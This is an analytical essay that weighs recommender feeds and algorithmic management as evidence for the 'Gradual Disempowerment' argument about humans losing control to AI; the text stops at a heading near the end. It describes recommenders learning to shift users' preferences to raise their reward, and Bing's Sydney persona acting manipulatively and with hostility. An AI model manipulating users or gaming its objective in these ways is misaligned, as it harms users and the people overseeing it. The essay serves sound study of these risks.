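# Recommender systems and algorithmic management as evidence in the "Gradual Disempowerment" argument

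## The argument and the earlier work behind its platform examples

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society's main systems through many small steps of AI adoption. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the idea in a January 2025 paper. *Position*, the peer-reviewed version that followed in July, contrasts this process with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers more often discuss (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper focuses on "societal systems", its term for the large structures that people shape and depend on, and covers three of them: the economy, culture and states.

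No machine in this story needs to plot against anyone. A firm hands a task to AI because the AI does it better or more cheaply, a ministry does the same, and whoever holds back loses ground to whoever does not. The authors build the case from six core claims, which in plain words run as follows:

1. People live with large societal systems, such as governments and markets, which they influence and which shape their future in turn. At present these systems are fairly well aligned, meaning that on the whole they give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
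2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human action, and the systems' need for human labour and thought. The need is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
3. If AI takes over the labour and the thought, both of these supports weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people did, and so make the outcomes worse.
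5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. A company can turn economic power into favourable regulation, and the regulation into more economic power.
6. If several systems drift at once, people are likely to end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. The authors class this as an existential catastrophe.

"Alignment" usually describes an AI system that does what its designers intend. "Gradual Disempowerment" extends the word to institutions, and much of its argument depends on this broader use, because it holds that aligning each AI system with its designers would not be enough to keep institutions aligned.

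"Gradual Disempowerment" uses coffee as an example, which helps distinguish explicit from implicit alignment. Explicit alignment is deliberate steering, as when drinkers boycott a brand over its treatment of growers or baristas go on strike. But most of the reason the coffee trade serves people has little to do with deliberate steering. The trade needs people to pick, roast, ship and brew, so employers have to pay them and keep them fit for work. Their wages let them buy what they want, including coffee, and sellers who ignore those wants go out of business. Implicit alignment is this pull towards human interests, which exists because a system needs human work and thought to run. An ordinary purchase does not fit neatly into either category. The paper lists consumer choice next to voting as an explicit control, though hardly anyone buying a coffee means to govern anything, and the money usually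 comes from a wage.

If machines pick the coffee, brew it and keep the accounts, coffee may well stay on sale, but the former workers have no wages to spend and can't strike effectively, because employers no longer need their labour. "Gradual Disempowerment" therefore argues that explicit control would weaken along with implicit alignment rather than replace it. It similarly argues that a government that relies on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

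Unlike the third claim, the fourth requires no displacement. Software could strengthen a bad incentive while everybody keeps their job, so the fourth claim is the natural place to look for existing cases.

### Two technologies already in use

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. It typically estimates how likely a user is to respond to each item and puts the likeliest at the top. Engagement optimisation means tuning such a system to increase measured use, such as clicks or viewing time. Companies can count clicks easily and use them to sell advertising, but it is much harder to measure whether users are glad they spent the time.

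Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, reward or dismiss workers. Examples include a ride-hailing app that allocates trips and suspends drivers whose ratings fall, and a warehouse system that times each worker's picking. The software takes over part of a manager's job, but the workers' labour is still as necessary as before.

Recommender systems and algorithmic management are both tempting to cite as precursors, meaning present-day cases offered as early or weaker forms of a predicted process. "Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025) mentions recommendation algorithms several times, mostly as short comparisons in its account of culture. It does not mention algorithmic management of workers, and the closest it comes is some discussion of automated business decisions.

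### Russell's argument about content selection

"Gradual Disempowerment" cites *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, for its claim about bad incentives. The claim doesn't mention any platform, and the citation is to the whole book. But the book's first chapter contains the best-known version of the platform argument, so anyone who follows the reference will reach it within a few pages.

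Engineers typically design the algorithms that select content on social media to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues that the way to do this is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like. It is easier to find items that a predictable user will click on, and clicks bring revenue. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so maximising click-through tends to push users towards the extremes. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an algorithm that learns from reward will learn to alter its environment, in this case the user's mind, when doing so increases its reward.

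He then blames this process for the return of fascism and for the breakdown of the social contract on which democracies rest. He adds that it might even finish off NATO and the European Union, though he acknowledges that the code had "a helping hand from some humans".

Some of these steps are more secure than others. The incentive follows almost directly from the scoring, because if some people are easier to predict, a system scored on prediction does better with more of them. It is plausible that extremists are easier to predict, but that is an empirical question. The claim that the algorithms in use have found this strategy is much less secure, and the claim that they changed the politics of continents is weaker still. Changing a person is hard, and the gain from doing so might easily be negligible compared with the gain from better predicting what the person already likes. Some apparent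 changes in preference may also not be real. If a feed introduces someone to a channel they had never heard of, their clicks change and become easier to predict, but their tastes may have stayed the same.

Russell's main purpose is to attack what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine optimises it. His argument does not depend on the historical claim. He argues that a machine more intelligent than its makers, if given the wrong objective, will achieve it at their expense. He calls social media "just a foretaste", produced by "fairly unintelligent algorithms". He repeated the example in the BBC Reith Lectures, where, according to Computing's *Social media*, he said that such algorithms are already more successful than any dictator in history at changing what people take in. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) states the worry more generally and more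 cautiously. Because human preferences change with experience, a machine meant to satisfy them might gradually mould them into something easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does for existing powers.

Russell's argument differs from the claim it supports in "Gradual Disempowerment". Russell describes a mistake in specification, in which somebody gives the machine an objective that leaves out what people care about. Kulveit and his co-authors describe a system that already rewards bad outcomes. A company that earns money from clicks may see no mistake in a feed that maximises them. The feed fits both descriptions, but the remedies differ. Better engineering might fix a badly chosen objective, but it would do little about a business that profits from the objective it chose.

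### Krueger's experiment with simulated readers

Krueger, one of the six authors, had worked on the same mechanism years before. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) begin *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the collision it predicted, but the researchers regard the shift in news recommendation as a form of cheating.

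Their main contribution is to separate the existence of an incentive from its effect on a learning system. An incentive is "present" if the behaviour would improve the score. It is "revealed" if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if it would not. A recommender trained only on immediate clicks gets no feedback on how its choices affect next month's audience, so the incentive to change that audience can be present but hidden.

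To see what might reveal a program's incentive to raise its own future score, the researchers tested population-based training. This method trains many copies of a system side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. They began with two deliberately tiny problems. In one, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, where cooperating loses half a point now but gains a full point on the next turn. The researchers told the program to count only the present turn, so it ought never to cooperate. Under ordinary training, programs mostly behaved as intended. Under population-based training with large populations, they often cooperated anyway, because copies that had cooperated earlier were scoring well when selection took place. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value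 of each action, also produced cooperation 80 to 90 percent of the time in three out of five runs, without a population.

They then built a toy news service. At each step a simulated user arrives, the recommender picks a type of article for the top slot, and the user clicks according to their interests. The recommender can change its users in two ways. Showing an article always raises that type of user's interest in the topic, and users become more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender was a small one-layer neural network. The team ran 20 trials with population-based training, using 20 copies of the recommender and selecting among them every ten steps, and compared them with trials that used the same random seeds but no population-based training.

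Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the make-up of the user base, and the interests moved further overall. After a few hundred steps, the service typically served a single type of user. Faster learning alone might have explained some of this, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60 percent accuracy, those trained with the population-based method shifted their users more than ordinary ones did, but below that level they shifted them less, which suggests that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the opportunity to shift users. A proposed remedy was to rotate the copies among separate environments so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked well in the tiny problems but failed in the news service.

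The experiment involved no real readers, and the authors stress that its users shift "by construction". It therefore assumes that feeds change people and is not evidence that they do. The pattern also held only when the starting mix of users was fairly even and the user base changed faster than individual interests. The experiment does establish that two recommenders with the same objective can treat their users differently because of how engineers trained and selected the recommenders, which is rather important for Russell's argument.

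Russell's step from "the incentive exists" to "the algorithm learns to use it" therefore needs a further condition, and a paper he later co-wrote supplies one. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that the direct incentive to manipulate arises in systems that engineers train to optimise over a long horizon, and they urge designers to estimate the shifts a recommender would cause before releasing it. Whether a real platform has this incentive thus depends heavily on engineering details that outsiders rarely see. Facebook has at least experimented with using deep reinforcement learning, which can plan ahead, to decide which notifications to send. And a company that runs rival versions of a feed for a month and keeps the best scorer is doing by hand something close to Krueger's selection among copies, even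 if each version optimises only for the next click.

### What an example can do for an argument

An example can support a premise, illustrate a mechanism, or show how far a trend has gone. People easily shift from one use to another, and each use requires different evidence.

To support the premise that AI follows bad incentives more effectively than people did, an example must compare the same incentive with and without the software and measure the harm. An illustration only needs to be clear, so an invented case, such as a simulation with made-up readers, can work well. Showing how far a trend has gone requires measurements over time, such as the share of people's reading that algorithms chose ten years ago and the share they choose now. It also requires some reason to think that the thing measured is part of the predicted process.

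The removal test helps to distinguish an example that supports a claim from one that only illustrates it, by asking whether the claim would lose support if the example were deleted. A doctor who warns that smoking causes cancer may mention an uncle who smoked and died of it. Leaving out the uncle would not weaken the warning, because its support comes from studies that followed thousands of smokers.

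Russell's case against the standard model would largely survive without the pages on social media. He would still have the general point that a capable machine with the wrong objective will achieve the wrong thing, which he traces back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. He would lose the "foretaste", his evidence that the trouble has already begun. Krueger's paper, by contrast, depends on its experiments. Without them, its claim that a change of training method can reveal a hidden incentive would be a conjecture.

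The test can mislead when several examples support the same claim, because each may look unnecessary while the others remain, so one has to delete them together. It also measures only how much a claim depends on an example, not whether the claim is true or the example is accurate.

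## Recommendation algorithms in the paper's account of culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They treat it as an evolutionary process, following the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Ideas and habits compete for adoption, and the ones that people readily copy and keep become more common. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as a recipe or a way of settling disputes does. Others spread by exploiting a psychological weakness or by coercion, much as a parasite spreads at its host's expense.

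On this theory, harmful ideas are parasites that have been kept in check by their need for human hosts. Living people have to hold an idea and pass it on, and a community that took up a ruinous one tended to lose out to its neighbours, so the idea disappeared along with the community. This implicit form of alignment limited the harm, though "Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that ideologies have still driven people to murder and genocide. People also align culture explicitly, by teaching, criticising and moderating content.

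AI threatens the limit because machines can also carry ideas. If programs write, select and read most of what circulates, an idea could flourish while the people around it did badly. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with the printing press, the video camera and web analytics, which changed how culture spread but still depended on people. They do not say which group recommender systems belong to. A recommender system does a job that editors used to do, but by predicting what people will respond to. If it sells advertising, it also depends on those people being alive and having money to spend, so the limit would still apply to a feed that ruined its viewers.

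### The passages on platforms

Feeds and social networks appear at five points in the argument, never for more than a sentence or so.

*Gradual Disempowerment* says that societies need time to develop "antibodies" against the risks of a new technology. It lists spam, online radicalisation, social media addiction and social media algorithms among the dangers that people have slowly learned to recognise, and it expects deepfakes, cleverer propaganda bots and digital romantic partners to arrive before societies have developed defences against them. Social media feeds are a fair example of this slow learning. Social networks had been in wide use for well over a decade before the first social media addiction case went to trial, and in March 2026 jurors in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently. At least 37 American states now restrict phones in schools,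 and 31 of those laws date from 2025 and 2026, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report in *Digital addiction* (2026). The verdict and the laws also show, somewhat reassuringly, that deliberate control can still catch up.

In its discussion of speed, "Gradual Disempowerment" says that A/B testing and recommendation algorithms "have already optimized content to be increasingly addictive", and that AI could find and exploit psychological weaknesses even more efficiently. (In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of something to different users and keeps whichever scores better.) The claim about addictive content has no citation, but it is the closest the paper's account of culture comes to present-day evidence for the fourth claim, that AI may follow bad incentives more effectively than people did. According to the paper, the risks of speed would arise "even if selection pressures remained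 human-centric", so the point about addictive content doesn't depend on the worry that ideas will stop needing human hosts.

People who make videos for a living learn what recommendation algorithms reward and adjust to it. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares this to a future in which human artists work mainly for an audience of AIs. The comparison is loose, as the paper acknowledges with the phrase "somewhat similarly". A recommender predicts what human viewers will click on or watch, so a creator who studies it is still trying to appeal to people, though through a rather distorting intermediary. An AI with purposes of its own would be a different sort of audience.

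The programmer and blogger Nicky Case goes much further than "Gradual Disempowerment" does. In *signal boost autumn 2025* (2025), Case argues that people are already disempowered as consumers of culture, because algorithms that nobody understands filter what they see. "Gradual Disempowerment" treats a world in which AI intermediaries curate people's culture as still to come. Its proposed measures of cultural disempowerment include how much popular content AI creates, but not how much of it algorithms select.

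In the paper's bleakest scenario for culture, AI-driven content becomes a superstimulus, an exaggerated version of something people are disposed to respond to. This content would be far more potent than today's social networks. The paper uses those networks only as a comparison, so if they turned out to be fairly harmless, the prediction would be just as likely, though less vivid. The imagined content would also exploit people for goals useful to AI systems, whereas a present-day feed serves the company that runs it.

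Finally, according to an appendix on how the economy influences culture, companies investing heavily in frontier AI own most of the largest social media sites. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, for example, and Google owns YouTube. This supports the fifth claim, that power in one system can be used to gain power in another. It is not evidence about ranking, because it would be equally true if every site showed posts in chronological order.

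### Sydney

"Gradual Disempowerment" applies the label "early example" to a chatbot persona, not a recommendation feed. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a persona called Sydney, which was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and at times manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and Sydney became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models can also play the part. Llama 3.1 405B does so after a few lines of prompting, and AI companies now usually adjust their public chatbots to keep the persona from emerging. The paper treats the actual harm as small and focuses on why Sydney persisted, which seems to be that machines represent and reproduce it easily.

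The Sydney persona fits the theory better than a recommendation feed does, because the theory predicts that machines will become hosts for culture. A language model can store the persona and produce new instances of it, while a recommender can only pass along videos that already exist. If people stop watching a video, it stops spreading.

Sydney is still an imperfect example. People did the copying in the middle of the loop, presumably because they found Sydney funny or alarming, which is the ordinary reason for passing something on. A model that plays Sydney when prompted has learned the character, but someone still had to want to see it. Sydney therefore illustrates machine reproduction fairly well but gives little evidence that an idea can spread without human interest.

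### An invented feed with three videos

An example with invented numbers shows which claims feeds can and can't support. Suppose a service has three videos. On average, people watch a bicycle repair lesson for 3 minutes, a comedy sketch for 6 and a filmed quarrel for 9. Viewers then rate from 0 to 10 whether each video was worth their time, giving the lesson 9, the sketch 6 and the quarrel 3. The company earns money from minutes watched and ignores the ratings.

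| How the feed chooses | Lesson / sketch / quarrel | Minutes per showing | Average worth | Shortfall from the best video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Rough forecast of minutes | 20% / 30% / 50% | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Accurate forecast of minutes | 0% / 0% / 100% | 9.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The rows differ only in how well the feed follows the same incentive. As the feed gets better at this, the company gains viewing minutes and viewers get less value, which illustrates the fourth claim on a small scale. An editor paid by the minute would also want to show the quarrel, but might guess wrongly or feel embarrassed.

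The result depends entirely on viewers giving lower scores to what they watch for longer. If they had given the lesson 3 and the quarrel 9, the same improvement in forecasting would have raised average worth from 6.0 to 6.9 and then to 9.0. A stronger optimiser does harm only where what it maximises conflicts with what people value, and whether that happens on real platforms is an empirical question.

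The table doesn't illustrate the third claim, which concerns the loss of human participation. People filmed all three videos, people watch them, and the accurate feed depends on its viewers as much as the random one does. An example of the third claim would need a video generator in place of the film-makers and software in place of much of the audience. The human scores could then fall to zero without costing the company anything, which is a different danger from the one in the table.

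### Evidence from real feeds

The closest real counterpart to the table is an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed these tweets together and asked the user about each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

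Overall, people preferred the algorithm's choices very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they liked its choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it picked were also much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its selection as a whole left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's internal tests had already found that the ranking makes people spend more time on the site. Increasing time spent on Twitter therefore conflicts with showing people what they prefer for political content, but the two mildly agree across the whole feed.

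The researchers then reordered the roughly twenty tweets by what each person said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. What people ask for isn't obviously what is good for them or their society. Kulveit and colleagues note the related problem that culture shapes the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

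The best evidence on addiction, which the audit doesn't measure, comes from an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran in 2020 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 39 percent during the payments and was still about 8 percent lower six weeks after they ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. Another group could set daily limits for their own apps, and 89 percent did so without being paid. The group's use fell by 16 percent. Combining these results with an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day.

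That is good evidence that many people use social media more than they would choose to in advance. It is weak evidence for the uncited claim that content has become *more* addictive because of testing and ranking. The experiment varied payments and time limits but not the ranking, and it took place in a single year, so it can't show a trend. Features that exploit weak self-control and features that people simply enjoy both increase time spent, but only the first kind makes users worse off. Allcott and colleagues call for more research to separate the two.

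Experiments that change the ranking itself are rarer, because platforms seldom cooperate. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for cooperation by using a browser extension to rearrange what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. One alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from credible outlets.

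If each platform had tuned its feed to hold people for as long as possible, any interference with the feed should reduce the time they spend there. Interference reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. X was apparently not holding people for as long as it could, so "already optimized" seems too strong, at least for that site. A better optimiser could therefore have gained more of their time, as the fourth claim predicts.

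The alternatives did not clearly leave users better off, either. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Users also reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms, mainly those who received added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, and well-being did not change. These effects are small, but they may understate what a platform could achieve. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones, and creators had no reason to adapt to a feed so few people saw.

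The effects of a feed algorithm may also persist after it is switched off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks of summer 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect on their views, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists and they kept following them. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties or users' well-being.

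This is evidence that a ranking can change people, which was an assumption in Krueger's simulation. It also helps explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. It makes the Twitter audit harder to interpret, because users may have followed accounts in its chronological baseline at the algorithm's suggestion. The shift could easily be a side effect of what X's algorithm promoted, so none of this shows that the ranking changed people in order to make them more predictable, which is what Russell's account proposes.

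Some of the harm that people blame on feeds may not require a ranking algorithm. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a network of 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile drawn from American survey data. The users could post, repost and follow one another. They formed partisan clusters, a few accounts collected most of the followers, and the more partisan users had slightly more influence.

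Half of each user's timeline consisted of popular posts from strangers, so the researchers overstate their result when they describe this as happening without recommendation algorithms. In a fairer test, they replaced the popular posts with recent ones. Inequality in followers then fell from 0.83 to 0.51, on a scale where 1 means that one account has them all. The partisan clusters remained, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. Ranking by popularity thus seems to explain the concentration of attention in this model, but not the clustering. Language models are uncertain stand-ins for people, however. As Case points out, their training data includes a great deal about polarisation on social media, and they may simply be reproducing it.

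### Removing the platform examples

Applying the removal test here means deleting all the platform passages together. This doesn't affect the theory of hosts, which rests on research into cultural evolution, or the prediction that machines could take over as hosts, which Sydney still illustrates. The passage on antibodies would be left without some of its precedents, but spam would remain. The claim that economic power spreads into culture would be left without a telling fact about ownership, though the paper also describes how the tobacco industry used its money to shape policy and public attitudes.

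Removing feeds from the account of culture weakens only the fourth claim. The account then has no present-day example of software following a bad incentive better than people did, and the claim rests on its general citation of Russell's book. But the sentence about addictive content cited no source, so the deletion removes an assertion more than evidence. The Twitter audit, public since 2023, would have supported the narrower statement that engagement ranking shows people political posts that are angrier and less wanted than those they would otherwise see.

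## Automated decisions in the paper's account of the economy

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025), Kulveit and colleagues mention automated decisions in two short passages of their account of the economy. Most of these decisions concern what to buy, sell or ship, and hiring is the only one that concerns workers. The paper does not discuss algorithmic management and mentions no gig drivers, warehouse quotas or software supervisors, so anyone who wants to use managed work as an example of its argument has to make the connection themselves.

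### Hiring, trading, logistics and shopping

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that businesses might increasingly use AI to decide whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to choose, and that consumers might rely on it for product recommendations. They cite a source only for the hiring part of this forecast. In *Ethics of AI-Enabled Recruiting and Selection*, Hunkenschroer and Luetge (2022) reviewed 51 articles on recruitment software, which can rank CVs, analyse video interviews and compare applicants' results in computer games with those of a company's best employees. Some of the articles report that human recruiters still have the final say, while others report that software already rejects candidates without them. The review therefore shows that AI has a role in hiring, but not what share of hiring decisions it makes. Hiring software also differs from algorithmic management, which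 directs people who already work for a company.

"Gradual Disempowerment" says that people have so far delegated only a "small amount of choices" to algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that individuals still guide most economic activity. In context, these three examples show how little has changed so far, so they are a concession in the paper's argument rather than evidence for it.

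The paper gives no figure for the "small amount", and the three technologies differ in how much they decide. A trading program can buy and sell shares on its own once someone starts it. A shop's recommender may put a particular kettle at the top of the page, but the customer still decides whether to buy one.

### How people would lose their place in the economy

Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could replace human labour, with the same effect on the whole economy that machines had on the coffee trade in their example. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of GDP for more than a century. If AI did the work, household spending would fall without redistribution on an unprecedented scale.

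"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that competition will push firms to hand decisions to AI. A firm that lets AI make investment and supply chain decisions may act faster and choose better than one that keeps people in close control, so firms that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind, possibly until they can't compete at all. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for software. And if firms and workers expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to invest in training for it, which makes automation more likely.

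"Gradual Disempowerment" combines two changes in its account of the economy that could happen separately, the replacement of workers and the automation of decisions. A taxi company could replace all its drivers with self-driving cars while managers still made all the decisions, or it could keep all its drivers and let software make the decisions. Algorithmic management resembles the second case, but the paper's argument about wages and spending depends on workers losing their jobs, as in the first.

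Wages are a poor guide to how far the process has gone. Kulveit and colleagues plot a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages today would be consistent with that prediction, and falling pay in one occupation would be weak evidence for it.

### Six ways to control a driver

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers control workers with algorithms and identifies six mechanisms: recommending, restricting, recording, rating, replacing and rewarding. Studies of the ride-hailing company Uber supply examples of all six.

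Recommending means prompting workers to make the choice their employer prefers. Uber has used data on braking and acceleration to suggest that a driver might need a rest. Restricting means limiting what workers can see or do. Uber hid a passenger's destination until the driver had accepted the trip, which made it hard to judge whether the trip was worth taking. Recording means collecting detailed data, such as a driver's location and the requests they turn down. Rating means turning passengers' scores and other data into a measure of performance. Replacing means quickly dismissing workers who perform badly and bringing in others, so a driver whose average rating falls too low can lose access to the app. Rewarding means giving drivers who comply more work, higher pay or more flexibility.

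Some of this vocabulary could mislead readers of "Gradual Disempowerment". Kellogg and colleagues use "replacing" to mean swapping one worker for another, not for a machine. They also list "disempowerment" among workers' experiences of algorithmic control, but they mean that workers have lost their say over their own work, not that a society has lost control of its economy.

The threat of replacement works only if other people are waiting to do the job. Kellogg and colleagues point out that employers made the same threat to assembly-line workers. Software lets employers carry it out faster and recruit from further away. Drivers lose discretion under this system, but some told researchers that they felt autonomous because the app let them make choices at each stage of the job.

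### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines how a change in Uber's software affected drivers' earnings. UK drivers have a legal right to copies of the data Uber holds on them, and 258 volunteered theirs, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber used to take a fixed percentage of each fare. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

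Uber drivers' average pay before fuel, insurance and other costs fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures are adjusted for inflation and count the time drivers spent waiting for work. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent, although its mean share stayed at 25 percent. Drivers also found it harder to know what they were agreeing to, because Uber stopped showing them what passengers had paid and barred them from asking.

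It is less clear how much of this the software caused. Hourly pay fell 14 percent if waiting time is counted, but only about 3 percent, from £37.01 to £35.91, if it is left out. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from longer waits between trips, which drivers blamed on a recruitment drive that put too many of them on the road. The study had no comparison group of drivers under the old pricing, and people who volunteer their data to a workers' rights organisation may have had more trouble with Uber than most.

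Both explanations suggest that drivers had a weak bargaining position, but not that Uber could do without them. Uber doesn't pay drivers to wait, so a surplus of drivers costs it little and makes each one easier to replace. But Uber makes its money from their driving, which gives it a strong reason to keep using human drivers. Binns and colleagues estimate that what Uber kept from each hour of driving, after paying the driver but before its other costs, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24.

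### Whether managed work is a precursor

Uber's software does much of what a dispatcher and a supervisor would otherwise do, so ride-hailing is a good precursor if the prediction is that firms will delegate decisions to software. Ride-hailing is also reasonable evidence that workers can lose bargaining power when an employer controls the information and can easily replace them.

Uber still has to offer enough money to get people to drive, and the drivers spend that money on things they want. Work therefore still funds consumption, even if the terms are worse, so Uber's algorithmic management is not evidence that implicit alignment has weakened. Deliberate control also still works to some extent. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers were workers rather than independent contractors, and Uber changed some of its practices as a result, though Binns and colleagues describe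 its compliance as partial.

The assembly line is a useful comparison. It let employers set the pace of work by machine and left workers much less free to move around or decide how to do a task. Workers responded by sabotaging equipment and collectively withholding effort. Withholding effort only threatens an employer who needs it, so even tightly controlled workers have leverage that they would lose if the factory could run without them.

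A better case for treating managed work as a precursor is that control passes to software before machines replace labour. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) describes firms shifting task allocation, evaluation and rewards from human discretion towards data-driven systems. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig work, includes dealing with a system instead of a person among the defining features of algorithmic management.

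"Gradual Disempowerment" offers this reading some support. Its claim about implicit alignment concerns human thought as well as labour, and thought includes a dispatcher's judgement and a driver's knowledge of where to wait on a Friday night. The driver's knowledge may become less useful when the pricing changes. Binns and colleagues found that models trained on trips from before dynamic pricing were often poor at predicting pay afterwards. The paper's account of the state goes further, because it treats the ability of officials and soldiers to question or refuse orders as a safeguard. A worker who receives instructions one at a time from an app has less opportunity to do either. On this view, labour is the last thing to be automated. By the time a machine can do the driving, the firm already has software to direct it, and few people remain in a position to object.

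This may well be the right order of events, but it leaves open who gains the control that workers lose. Uber's managers chose to introduce dynamic pricing, and Uber kept more of the money. Kellogg and colleagues argue that employers who describe their systems as fully automated may be deliberately understating their own role in adjusting them. When power moves from drivers to a company's managers, it becomes more concentrated, but humans still hold it. "Gradual Disempowerment" is mainly about a further step, in which the managers lose that power too.

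That further step would need different evidence, such as executives who could no longer understand or override their own systems, or firms that lost business because they kept people in charge. Kellogg and colleagues instead describe platforms that offer similar work but manage it differently. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, left workers competing for jobs and constantly on call, while CloudFactory controlled the flow of tasks so that workers could choose their hours more freely. Competition had evidently not yet forced both companies into the same system, though this doesn't show which will last longer.

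### How common algorithmic management is

For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries whether their firms provided any of 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States 90 percent said yes, compared with 81 percent in France, 78 percent in Germany and Spain, 76 percent in Italy and 40 percent in Japan.

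| Share of managers whose firms provide | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These numbers are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes software that only collects data about workers, and the software doesn't have to use AI, so a firm with an electronic time clock could count. Tools that punish poor performance are much rarer, at 14 percent across all six countries.

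The managers' answers are also mixed on whether control has passed to software. Sixty percent of those using the tools said their own decisions had improved, which the OECD attributes partly to managers having more autonomy. But 27 percent said people could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable for wrong decisions. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), concludes that most current applications assist human managers rather than fully automate their decisions, though they often make work more intense.

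A newer survey of workers rather than managers produced much lower figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers in all 27 member states in 2024 and 2025 for its *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). The sample was over 70,000, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Software automatically set the schedules of 24 percent of workers and allocated tasks to 21 percent. In Poland, it allocated tasks to 40 percent. Only 2 percent of workers in the EU were subject to all the main types of both digital monitoring and algorithmic management. The two surveys' results are compatible because the OECD's figures fully count a firm that uses one tool on a few employees.

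Neither survey measures what matters most to the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment". Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. Setting a weekly roster is hardly a major corporate decision, though it matters a great deal to the workers on it. Each survey also covers only one period, so neither can show whether people's share of the decisions is shrinking.

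## What the authors said after January 2025

### A newspaper essay and a conference paper

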